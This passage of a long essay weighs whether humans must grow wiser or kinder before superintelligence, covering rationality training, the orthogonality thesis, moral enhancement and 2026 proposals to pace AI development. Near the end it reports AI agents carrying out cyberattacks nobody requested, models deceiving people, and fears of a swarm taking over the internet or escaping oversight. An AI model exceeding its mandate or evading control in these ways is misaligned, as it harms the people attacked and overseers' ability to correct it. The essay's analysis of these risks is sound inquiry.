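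The lawyer was also disappointed because he had expected rationalist tycoons, Olympians and mayors, and five years later he saw "a handful of reasonably happy rationalist families" and some engineers who were perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more productive. Another reader answered that CFAR's alumni had helped to run the Future of Life Institute, whose conference led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million for AI safety. If that account is right, CFAR did affect the field. But a conference needs volunteers and contacts, which a social club might have supplied without improving anyone's reasoning.

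Someone else asked whether leading AI experts need such training, since they must already think well to have mastered their subject. This reader thought that specialised knowledge matters far more than general thinking skill, and suggested that AI researchers work with philosophers, as doctors do in medical ethics. Another reader replied with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped to discover that people underestimate how long their plans will take. Kahneman's team was writing a course on judgement and expected to finish in about two years. He then asked a colleague how similar teams had done, and learned that about 40 per cent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years.

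The story shows that experts can fail to use what they know, even about their own speciality. It is just as awkward for CFAR, because it suggests that knowing about a bias may do little to prevent it. Asking how long similar projects had taken did help, and anyone can copy that habit. But it works poorly for superintelligence, because there are no similar projects to ask about.

### Which requirement the training could meet

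CFAR's 2016 mission assumed a narrow form of the safety version, one of the four versions of the human-growth requirement. Salamon asked only "relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk" to become wiser, not humanity as a whole. The mission did not imply that machines needed better human thinkers to surpass people. The value version had some support on LessWrong. *Less Wrong 2009 articles summaries* includes the claim that people's reluctance to let an outside power control their future is a real part of morality, though someone can hold that view without attending a workshop.

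Training adults takes days rather than the generation that biological methods require, so it could help even if superintelligence is close. MIRI went on using such training. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris says that the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops he worked on included material on thinking more effectively.

Like higher intelligence, though, rationality training could speed up dangerous work as well as safety research. Salamon wanted to recruit machine-learning students, who might do either, so CFAR would have to improve their judgement about danger, not just their productivity.

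CFAR's results do not show an improvement in judgement of that kind. They make it fairly likely that a workshop helps some young adults feel and work better. That is a good reason to attend one, but it supports premise 5 of the safety argument, that people can improve human minds in time, only for a kind of improvement that premise 4 does not require. A more relevant trial would randomly assign AI researchers to training now or a year later. Before the second group began, both groups would forecast AI developments over the next few months and look for errors deliberately hidden in arguments that a system is safe. If the trained group did no better at either task, the case for training as preparation for superintelligence would be weak.

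## Whether people must become morally better as well as cleverer

Training in rationality aims to improve judgement, but people with excellent judgement can still be selfish or cruel. Some singularitarians at first hoped that a mind that became intelligent enough would also become good. If so, nobody would have to improve human character separately, and it would hardly matter who built the first superintelligence. But if intelligence does not bring goodness, making people cleverer might make the world more dangerous.

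### Yudkowsky's early faith in intelligence

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality", because people decide what to do by thinking. He therefore hoped that a greater intelligence would find the moral arguments people still lack. In an April 2001 revision, he wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether superhuman ethics would look like kindness or love.

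Accepting the consequence of this view, he wrote that if superintelligences broke people up for spare atoms, perhaps they would be right, and people clever enough to understand the reasons would agree to die.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that his parents used to tell him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence, for instance when he questioned their religion. He concluded that people who belittled intelligence did not understand it. When someone later objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this as another case of belittling intelligence. He reasoned that he had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. In that game, each of two players gains by cheating, but both do badly if both cheat.

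In 1997 he tried to turn the belief into a proof, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *q* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *U* the value that an action would have in that case. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero. The expected value of the action is then

*q* × *U* + (1 − *q*) × 0

If nothing matters, every action has zero value, so that possibility cannot affect the choice. Yudkowsky concluded that people should act as if life had a meaning. Since philosophers had failed to find it, he argued, people should build a superintelligence to find it. He also argued that anyone who objected that the machine might kill everybody had to believe either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and that the second belief left them no grounds for objecting.

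The arithmetic is correct, but the argument leaves out the possibility that people have good reason to want to stay alive and that the machine understands this perfectly and doesn't care. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that whatever is truly right must be able to motivate every possible mind that understands it.

Yudkowsky began to change his mind because of a small objection. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might prefer a machine not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to regret his help, so he began to design a fallback morality in case the machine did not discover one by itself. This forced him to ask for the first time how a programmer would put a morality into a machine. Over the next few years he stopped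 believing that intelligence alone would make a machine moral.

### Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the opposite view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle serve almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

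He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this narrow meaning with a man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very skillfully to satisfy it. A machine might likewise lack some part of reason that morality requires and still be very good at achieving its goals.

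The dispute is much older than computers. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) contrasts the orthogonality thesis with the Kantian tradition, in which more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. The Kantian case is reasonable, since a machine that can reason about physics, law and human psychology can presumably reason about ethics too.

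But the machine must also be motivated to act on its conclusions. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) lists three claims that must all be true for intelligence to guarantee good behaviour: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If each claim had a 60 per cent chance of being true, and the three were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 22 per cent.

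Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, to whom that paper replies, accuse Bostrom's side of using two meanings of "intelligence". The machine is supposed to be general enough to outthink people at everything, yet it never asks whether its goal is worth pursuing. This complaint about the definition is fair, but a machine could answer that question by the standard of the goal it already has. Bostrom points out that agents usually have a reason to protect their goals, because a machine that gives up the goal of making paperclips will make fewer of them. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) adds that the Kantian argument applies only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and that a machine might be extremely effective without having any.

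The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it does not show that real machines will have strange goals. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discuss the worst outcomes as if they had shown them to be likely. He also thinks their worries apply mainly to machines that maximise a fixed reward. He contrasts these with David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of intelligence as open-ended development, in which a system keeps reorganising itself along with its surroundings. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise rejects a strict separation of intelligence from values, because organisms evolved to learn what they need to survive and flourish.

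Both objections make the sand-counting machine look less realistic, but neither shows that intelligence brings benevolence. A wolf's intelligence also evolved along with its values, which do not include kindness to sheep. A machine whose goals develop freely might develop good or bad ones, and its makers would find it harder to predict which.

### Whether enhanced people would differ from machines

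An enhanced person would start with human motives. Bostrom notes that a digital mind copied from a human brain might also inherit such motives and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent, though the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. People are also less protective of their goals than his ideal agents. They often let their values drift, partly because they don't know exactly what those values are, and some want to become more compassionate.

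For such people, extra intelligence could be morally useful. They might discover that a group they fear is harmless, or notice that they are breaking a rule they apply to everyone else. Some experimental evidence suggests that cleverer people cooperate better. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos grouped participants by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma many times. The higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate more in games where cheating brought a quick gain but a later loss, though the groups behaved much alike in games without this trade-off.

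The result suggests better foresight rather than greater kindness, since an intelligent swindler can also see the value of a good reputation. Intelligence also helps people defend what they already want to believe. Yudkowsky says he was skilled at refuting other people's arguments and would have found the gap in his own if he had wanted to.

The orthogonality thesis therefore applies to enhanced humans in a weaker form. More intelligence may help decent people act on their values, but it mainly makes people with little sympathy for others more capable of harm.

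### Persson and Savulescu's case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu used this last danger to argue for moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of moral motives or judgement. *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008) starts from the claim that destroying is easier than protecting. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few will have a chance to save as many lives. A body or a city needs many things to work at once, so an attacker can stop it by making one of them fail.

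Science makes this imbalance worse. As knowledge of biology and other fields spreads, smaller groups and eventually individuals may be able to make weapons that once took the resources of a state. Drugs, implants or genetic changes that made people cleverer would speed this up, and so increase the danger unless people also became morally better. Persson and Savulescu acknowledged good reasons for cognitive enhancement too, and did not claim to have weighed them all. They concluded that if research on cognitive enhancement continues, research on moral enhancement must accompany it.

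In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu added slower disasters such as climate change. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about their relatives, their friends and the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and hardly responsible at all when millions of others contribute to the same harm. The death of a thousand strangers does not feel a thousand times worse than the death of one. Voters have these weaknesses, so democratic governments find it hard to ask for sacrifices on behalf of foreigners or later generations. Persson and Savulescu thought that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, and that biomedical treatment might therefore strengthen them alongside ordinary moral education.

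This argument applies the safety version of the human-growth requirement to character, but its two dangers, terrorism and climate change, call for very different amounts of improvement. Suppose that one person in a million would kill everyone if they could, and that a new technology gives a hundred million people the means. About a hundred of them would be willing to use it. A treatment that halved the number of such people would still leave fifty, any one of whom could kill everyone. A moderate improvement in the average person would help with climate change, however, because nobody does much of the damage alone. Moral enhancement therefore looks more useful against climate change than against terrorism, although terrorism was the more urgent part of the 2008 argument.

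Persson and Savulescu saw that the people who most need a treatment to make them morally better would be the least willing to take it. They therefore suggested that if a safe one ever exists, it should be compulsory, as schooling is. Their proposal helped provoke a dispute about freedom.

### Freedom, and who would choose the treatment

John Harris supports most kinds of human enhancement, but in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) he objected to moral enhancement. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man able to stand, "though free to fall". Harris argued that a person is good only if they could have done wrong and chose not to, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away a valuable freedom without making anyone virtuous.

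Harris also doubted that stronger moral feelings would help. People can sympathize with the wrong person, and strong dislike may be the right response to someone who enjoys hurting others. He thought many moral failings, such as racism, rest partly on false beliefs, which education and better reasoning can correct. He therefore trusted cognitive enhancement more than Persson and Savulescu did.

They answered that a moral treatment need not make wrongdoing impossible. A kind person could steal from a friend but sees strong reasons not to, and nobody thinks kind people are less free than thieves. If a drug gave other people the same sympathy, they would be as free as kind people are. This seems a good answer to Harris, at least for treatments that leave people able to think about their reasons and reject them.

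In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Persson and Savulescu went further. They imagined a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and, when somebody is about to commit a terrible crime, changes that person's mind without their noticing. People would lose the freedom to commit murder, but Persson and Savulescu argued that protecting the victims could be worth that loss. The computer would stop the few people whom milder treatments might miss. However, safety would then depend on the computer, as it did on the benevolent machine in the earlier thought experiment, and people would not have to become any better.

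Morally imperfect people would have to choose the improvement, a problem that Persson and Savulescu acknowledged. Russell had already feared in 1924 that governments would use such treatments to make people obedient. Even honest researchers could mistake the prejudices of their own time for morality.

One reply is that ordinary upbringing has the same problem and still works fairly well. Imperfect parents sometimes raise children who are better than they are and who then criticise them. The comparison is encouraging for small, voluntary and reversible treatments, but less so for compulsory ones, because moral progress depends on people willing to argue back, and a treatment that made everyone more agreeable could leave fewer of them.

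### What the drug trials found

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and in the bond between parents and infants, was the first substance to raise hopes of a moral drug. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo. Each man then decided how much money to send to a stranger, who received triple that amount and chose how much to return, if any. Of the 29 men who received oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who received the placebo.

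With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Later studies gave mixed results, and when Nave, Camerer and McCullough combined them in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (2015), the average effect was close to zero. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020), Declerck and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 677 people, having fixed their methods and analysis in advance, and found no overall effect on trust.

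Even if oxytocin reliably increased trust, that would not always be a moral improvement, since trusting a swindler benefits only the swindler. In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu and colleagues reported that the hormone made Dutch men favour their own group over outsiders. This finding also needs caution, given the record of other oxytocin studies. If it is correct, the spray strengthens the same narrow loyalty that Persson and Savulescu wanted to overcome.

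Drugs that act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, have given more interesting results. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett and colleagues gave the antidepressant citalopram to a small group of healthy volunteers. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, at least when the example was emotionally vivid. They also became less likely to reject unfair offers of money. Whether these changes are improvements depends on one's moral theory. A strict utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would think the first change made people morally worse.

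In a larger experiment, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Crockett and colleagues gave 89 people either citalopram or a placebo. They then measured how much money the participants would give up to prevent mildly painful electric shocks:

| | To spare themselves one shock | To spare a stranger one shock |
|---|---|---|
| placebo | 35p | 44p |
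| citalopram | 60p | 73p |

The drug raised both amounts by roughly two thirds. People on the placebo paid about 26 per cent more to spare a stranger than themselves, and those on citalopram paid about 22 per cent more. Citalopram seems to have made people more averse to causing pain in general, without making them more concerned for others relative to themselves. That could still be useful in someone who is inclined to hurt people. But the experiment tested a single dose on choices in a laboratory, so it does not show how anyone would behave over months at home or at work.

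Persson and Savulescu themselves said in 2008 that effective moral enhancement was probably a long way off, and these results give little reason to disagree. It would also be very hard to test the treatment against the danger that worried them most. If only one person in a million would release a deadly virus, a trial with a thousand participants will almost certainly include no such person.

### Goertzel's proposal of growth, joy and choice

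If moral treatments for people are far off, designers might put good values into machines instead. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) proposed three such values. By "Transcension" he meant a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology, whether suddenly or over thousands of years. Unlike the young Yudkowsky, he did not think reason alone could find the right values, because reasoning starts from premises, and people have to choose the most basic ones in some other way.

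Goertzel reached his proposal by correcting simpler ones. A machine that aimed only to maximise happiness could fill the universe with one unending wave of pleasure and let everything else disappear, including thought and humanity. He therefore added growth as a second aim, defining it broadly as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This ruled out constant bliss, but a machine with both aims might well replace human beings, who are far from maximally happy and complex and, he wrote, are "basically begging to be transcended".

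Goertzel's third value was choice. His full principle, Voluntary Joyous Growth, is to maximise happiness, growth and choice together, so that people may choose to be unhappy or to stay as they are. His machine would thus treat human growth as good but not require it for survival.

But the protection is only partial, because the machine has to weigh happiness, growth and choice against one another. Suppose it scores each from 0 to 10. Leaving a contented, unambitious man alone scores 5 for happiness, 1 for growth and 10 for choice. Transforming him against his will scores 9, 9 and 0. If happiness and growth each count for 40 per cent of the total and choice for 20 per cent, leaving him alone scores 4.4 and transforming him scores 7.2. If choice counts for 60 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each, leaving him alone scores 7.2 and transforming him scores 3.6. Goertzel accepted that free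 choice was not an absolute rule. When two beings want incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall, and that might often be the machine.

Goertzel's "growth" is also much broader than moral growth, since a civilisation can become more complex without becoming kinder. An elaborate bureaucracy for torturing people would contain many new patterns. His principle also values happiness, which counts against such a society, but it doesn't require anyone to become more just. Goertzel contrasted his abstract values with Yudkowsky's emphasis on preserving what is humane. Three months later, Yudkowsky published his plan for a machine that would work out humanity's wishes instead of following a formula.

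Goertzel was tentative about these ideas and wanted experiments on early, primitive AI systems first. He also thought that designers should teach machines ethical behaviour as well as build ethical principles into their architecture. Many religious thinkers and philosophers would say that, at least in people, the teaching matters more than the architecture because character comes from practice.

### Whether anyone can install character

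Aristotle argued that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building. Practice strengthens a good impulse and also teaches people how to act on it. A generous person has to know whom to help, how much to give and when a gift would humiliate someone, and they learn this from many cases. A drug or an implant might supply the impulse at once, but it is hard to see how it could supply the experience.

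The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters makes a more pessimistic objection in *Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future* (2011). Peters does not oppose biotechnology, and has defended stem-cell research. But he thinks transhumanists have a naive belief in progress because they overlook sin, the human tendency to turn good things to evil purposes. Greater intelligence makes people better at doing this. Peters expects the final cure for sin to come from God, not from anything people can make.

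Blackford called his reply *Trite Truths About Technology*. Transhumanists already know that people misuse technology, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky have written about it at length for years. Persson and Savulescu also agree with Peters that power is growing faster than goodness, but they think bad behaviour comes partly from biology, so treatment might reduce it. Peters attributes it to a broken relationship with God, which no treatment could repair. Someone who does not share his faith has no particular reason to accept that explanation, but can still accept his warning about misuse.

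Faruque (2026), in *Immortality through AI*, criticises Kurzweil from the standpoint of Islamic philosophy. He praises Kurzweil for valuing love, knowledge and beauty, and for wanting people to live longer, healthier lives. Most of his criticism concerns consciousness, which he thinks no pattern of information can reproduce. But he also objects to Kurzweil's account of spiritual growth. Kurzweil has written about a small region of the brain, nicknamed the "God module", that becomes active during religious experiences, and he expects technology to increase people's capacity for spiritual insight. As Faruque reads him, people will be able to have such experiences at will, without the disciplined practice they once required.

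In the tradition Faruque describes, the self lies between body and spirit and can develop upwards or downwards. Every person has an innate disposition towards the good, called *fitra*, but has to cultivate the virtues in ways that suit their time and place, and needs other people to do so. Faruque thinks that Kurzweil's programme is too individualistic and puts technical mastery ahead of ethical and communal life.

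A strong point against Kurzweil is that having an experience doesn't make someone virtuous. Someone might use an implant to feel boundless love for an hour every morning and then cheat a business partner in the afternoon. Mystics of many religions would judge the experience by the life that follows it.

One transhumanist answer comes from Kurzweil, who complains, in Faruque's account, that his brain evolved for prehistoric conditions and has habits and fears he cannot remove by effort. He hopes that merging with AI will let people act in line with their values. This addresses a real problem, since many people fail to do so despite years of sincere practice. But merging would not improve people whose values are bad, and it might make them more effective at acting on those values.

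Another answer is that nobody builds a character from nothing. Some children are naturally calm and affectionate while others struggle with a violent temper, but people still give the calm children credit when they grow up to be kind. If an unearned temperament is compatible with virtue, perhaps an artificial one is too. James Hughes, in *Moral Enhancement Requires Multiple Virtues* (2015), accepts part of the virtue tradition and argues that improving a single trait is not enough. For example, compassion without self-control or good judgement can lead people to make promises they don't keep.

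The most plausible answer combines technology with practice, as More did when he recommended meditation alongside brain-enhancing drugs. A man with a violent temper might take a drug that gives him a few more seconds before he reacts, and use those seconds to learn patience. The drug would make the practice possible without giving him the virtue itself. Combining the two answers much of Faruque's objection and all of Aristotle's, but not Peters's.

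It also leaves no hope of a quick cure. If character still needs years of practice, moral enhancement will be slow even after someone invents a good drug, and it would come too late if the shorter forecasts for superintelligence are right. The religious traditions have no faster method. They have taught prayer, fasting and charity for thousands of years, and most of their followers have still had ordinary faults. That would not surprise Peters, but anyone who hopes to make humanity safe through practice alone has to explain why the next few decades would be different.

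## Better institutions or slower technology

Some people accept that technology is growing dangerous but do not demand that individuals become cleverer or kinder in time, because character takes years of practice, while a parliament can pass a law within weeks and a company can stop training a model in an afternoon. Those who trust institutions deny premise 4 of the safety argument, that the ability to use power well must lie in human minds. Others want to slow technology down to give whatever has to catch up with it more time.

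### Garreau's Prevail scenario

In *Radical Evolution* (2005), the journalist Joel Garreau described three futures. In "Heaven", which he based largely on Kurzweil, technology rapidly overcomes disease and poverty. In "Hell", based on the fears of the computer scientist Bill Joy, the same technologies wreck the world. Garreau noticed that in both stories technology determines what happens while people mostly watch. In "Prevail", people keep choosing and improvising, often clumsily, and the outcome depends on what they do.

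Garreau took much of this scenario from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality. Lanier does not think chip speed is a good measure of progress, partly because software stays unreliable however fast the hardware gets. He would rather measure how many people can connect with one another, and how richly. By that measure, the printing press and the telephone were great advances because they let people share what they knew, while a computer a thousand times faster than the last one might add nothing.

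One of Garreau's examples is United Airlines Flight 93, which hijackers seized on 11 September 2001. Passengers phoned people on the ground, learned that other hijackers had flown planes into buildings, and attacked the cockpit about half an hour after the hijacking began. Everyone on board died, but the plane never reached its target. The passengers understood the new danger and responded to it before the air force could, relying on telephones, one another and great courage rather than any increase in intelligence.

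But the hijackers had also planned together, so connection helps people do harm as well as good. Lanier cares about the quality of connections as well as their number, but judging quality is harder than counting telephones. He came to think some kinds of connection make people worse, and in 2018 he published *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now*.

### Carrico on politics and destiny

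Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric, thought that talk about the singularity made a good collective response less likely. In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), a blog post, he accepted that technology would bring sweeping changes but objected to "superlative" talk, which treats technology as if it developed by itself and gives it an almost sacred importance. He argued that people who talk this way lose sight of the social and political struggles that shape technology, and that they "skew democratic deliberation" by making questions that citizens ought to decide seem already settled. Hughes had made a similar complaint about the Extropians' politics, but Carrico extended it to superlative talk in general.

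A month later, in *A Superlative Schema* (Carrico, 2007), he matched three futurist hopes with the traditional attributes of God, and offered a more modest aim in place of each:

| Attribute of God | Futurist hope | Carrico's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| knows everything | superintelligence | well-supported beliefs in science, law, ethics and other fields |
| can do anything | vastly extended powers, especially very long life | healthcare and public policy based on consent |
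| is perfectly good | superabundance | public investment, private enterprise and shared problem-solving |

Carrico's alternatives all require people to work together. He wrote that "we will never transcend our need of one another", because even posthumans would be finite.

Nick Tarleton, whose earlier comment had prompted the September post, replied that a small group with modest resources might build a general AI and gain a large advantage over everyone else. He said the likelihood of this is mostly a technical question, which nobody can answer by studying the psychology of the people who ask it. Carrico answered that monks who debate how many angels fit on a pinhead also have a technical discussion, with clever and less clever participants, and that an outsider can judge it without joining the monastery. Another commenter then asked in what year it would first have been useful to discuss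 nuclear weapons in public. This is a good question because discussion that begins only after a weapon exists may come too late to influence it.

In the comments on another of Carrico's posts, *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader whom others called "Utilitarian" conceded that literal immortality is impossible, that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglect politics, and that many transhumanists are dogmatic libertarians. But he pointed out that critics can also compare environmentalism and socialism to religions, so they still have to examine what a movement claims. He asked Carrico's side how improbable they thought advanced AI was. A commenter called jimf recalled a man in the Singularity Institute's circle who had said, apparently in earnest, that he had almost destroyed the world by trying to write an AI over Christmas. Jimf put the chance of that at "a fat zero". Utilitarian agreed about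 the Christmas project, but thought published research on AI's implications might still make later corporate or military projects safer.

Tarleton conceded that motives deserve more attention when a technology needs the resources of a state or a huge corporation. Leading AI systems now need such resources, so by Tarleton's test Carrico was right to care about who controls their development. But Carrico was wrong to treat the technical debate mainly as a distraction, because a legislature cannot sensibly regulate self-improving AI without some idea of whether it is five or five hundred years away.

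### What Wood asks of developers and governments

David Wood, who chairs London Futurists, takes the technical danger seriously and looks for a political answer. His book *The Singularity Principles* (2022) makes twenty-one recommendations for managing technologies that could cause enormous disruption. They cover a project's goals, the product's design, the developers' conduct, and enforcement.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run a country's electricity grid. Under Wood's principles, its developers would first ask whether this is desirable at all, and whom it might harm besides the customers. They would invite criticism from people with different backgrounds and consider rare disasters as well as ordinary faults. They would reject any design that nobody can explain, let outsiders verify and audit the system, and keep a human able to oversee it. The government would write the principles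 into law, hold the company accountable, punish it if it spread disinformation, and halt the project if it ignored the principles.

Most of this requires competent professionals, but they need not be unusually wise or virtuous to do such work as finding a missing safety test in an audit. Accountants, building inspectors and air-traffic controllers already make modern life much safer than it would be if it relied on the average person's judgement.

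The principles about opacity and enforcement are harder to put into practice. Companies cannot fully explain how today's leading AI systems reach their answers, so a government that applied Wood's rule strictly would have to stop most of the industry. It would have to act against some of the country's richest companies, possibly before anything had gone badly wrong. The rules therefore still require some good character, because a few legislators and officials would need the courage to enforce them.

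### Whether groups adapt faster than brains

Garreau and Wood both assume that groups can change faster than individual minds. We can test this assumption against the career of the American engineer Thomas Midgley. In the 1920s he helped to introduce leaded petrol and then led the development of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. Both turned out to be dangerous, and people responded to one much faster than the other.

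In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987, thirteen years after the first warning, governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. If people had instead tried to solve the problem by raising a more intelligent generation, its oldest members would have been at most thirteen by then. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the agreement, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

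Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, and in 1925 public-health experts warned that exhaust fumes might poison the public too. But the industry paid for much of the research into the risk, and sales continued. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol for cars only in the 1970s and finished in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the warning. Lead damages children's brains, so the slow response of institutions left many people less intelligent than they would have been.

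CFCs were easier to control than leaded petrol, partly because few companies made them, substitutes were within reach, and independent scientists could measure the damage. The leading AI systems also come from a few companies. But as with leaded petrol, much of the evidence about AI's dangers comes from the companies selling it, and nobody has a safe substitute that would do everything those companies hope for.

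Even thirteen years may be too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Groups can adapt faster than brains and still fall behind AI, which is why some people want to slow its development.

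### The calls to pace AI development in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary".

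By the next day 1,224 people had signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

An early count, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed the statement, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google, including DeepMind. Most employees did not sign, though some may not have seen the statement and others may have worried about their jobs. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's company, xAI, conspicuously missing.

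Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was far too mild. He said that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once, and the engineers would not begin their statement by praising better commutes. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain a self-improving machine.

Amodei asked for more in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

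- each leading AI company gives independent evaluators lasting access, like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

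Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Amodei did not propose halting training, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too, and Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The governments that mattered most were unwilling. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

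Some things nevertheless changed that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies had signed in September. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Amodei now wanted legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

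Mowshowitz replied two days later in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators were not getting the full access the companies had promised, partly because the companies had trade secrets to protect. He also feared that a company could satisfy a law on risk reports without taking the risks seriously. The plan's central measure, limits on speed, was still only a proposal.

### What the extra time is for

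Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time mainly for alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use it to run the companies more carefully, find out what happens inside the models, and test them for longer. He wants the public to have time to discuss how to use the technology, too.

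The July signatories wanted time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Seventy added public comments. In the first 34 comments in akrolsmir's copy, signatories mention safety research, laws, international agreements and social understanding, but none asks for smarter or better individuals. Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher at Meta, wants AI safety to advance "in lockstep with AI capabilities", which is the human-growth requirement with safety research substituted for human growth.

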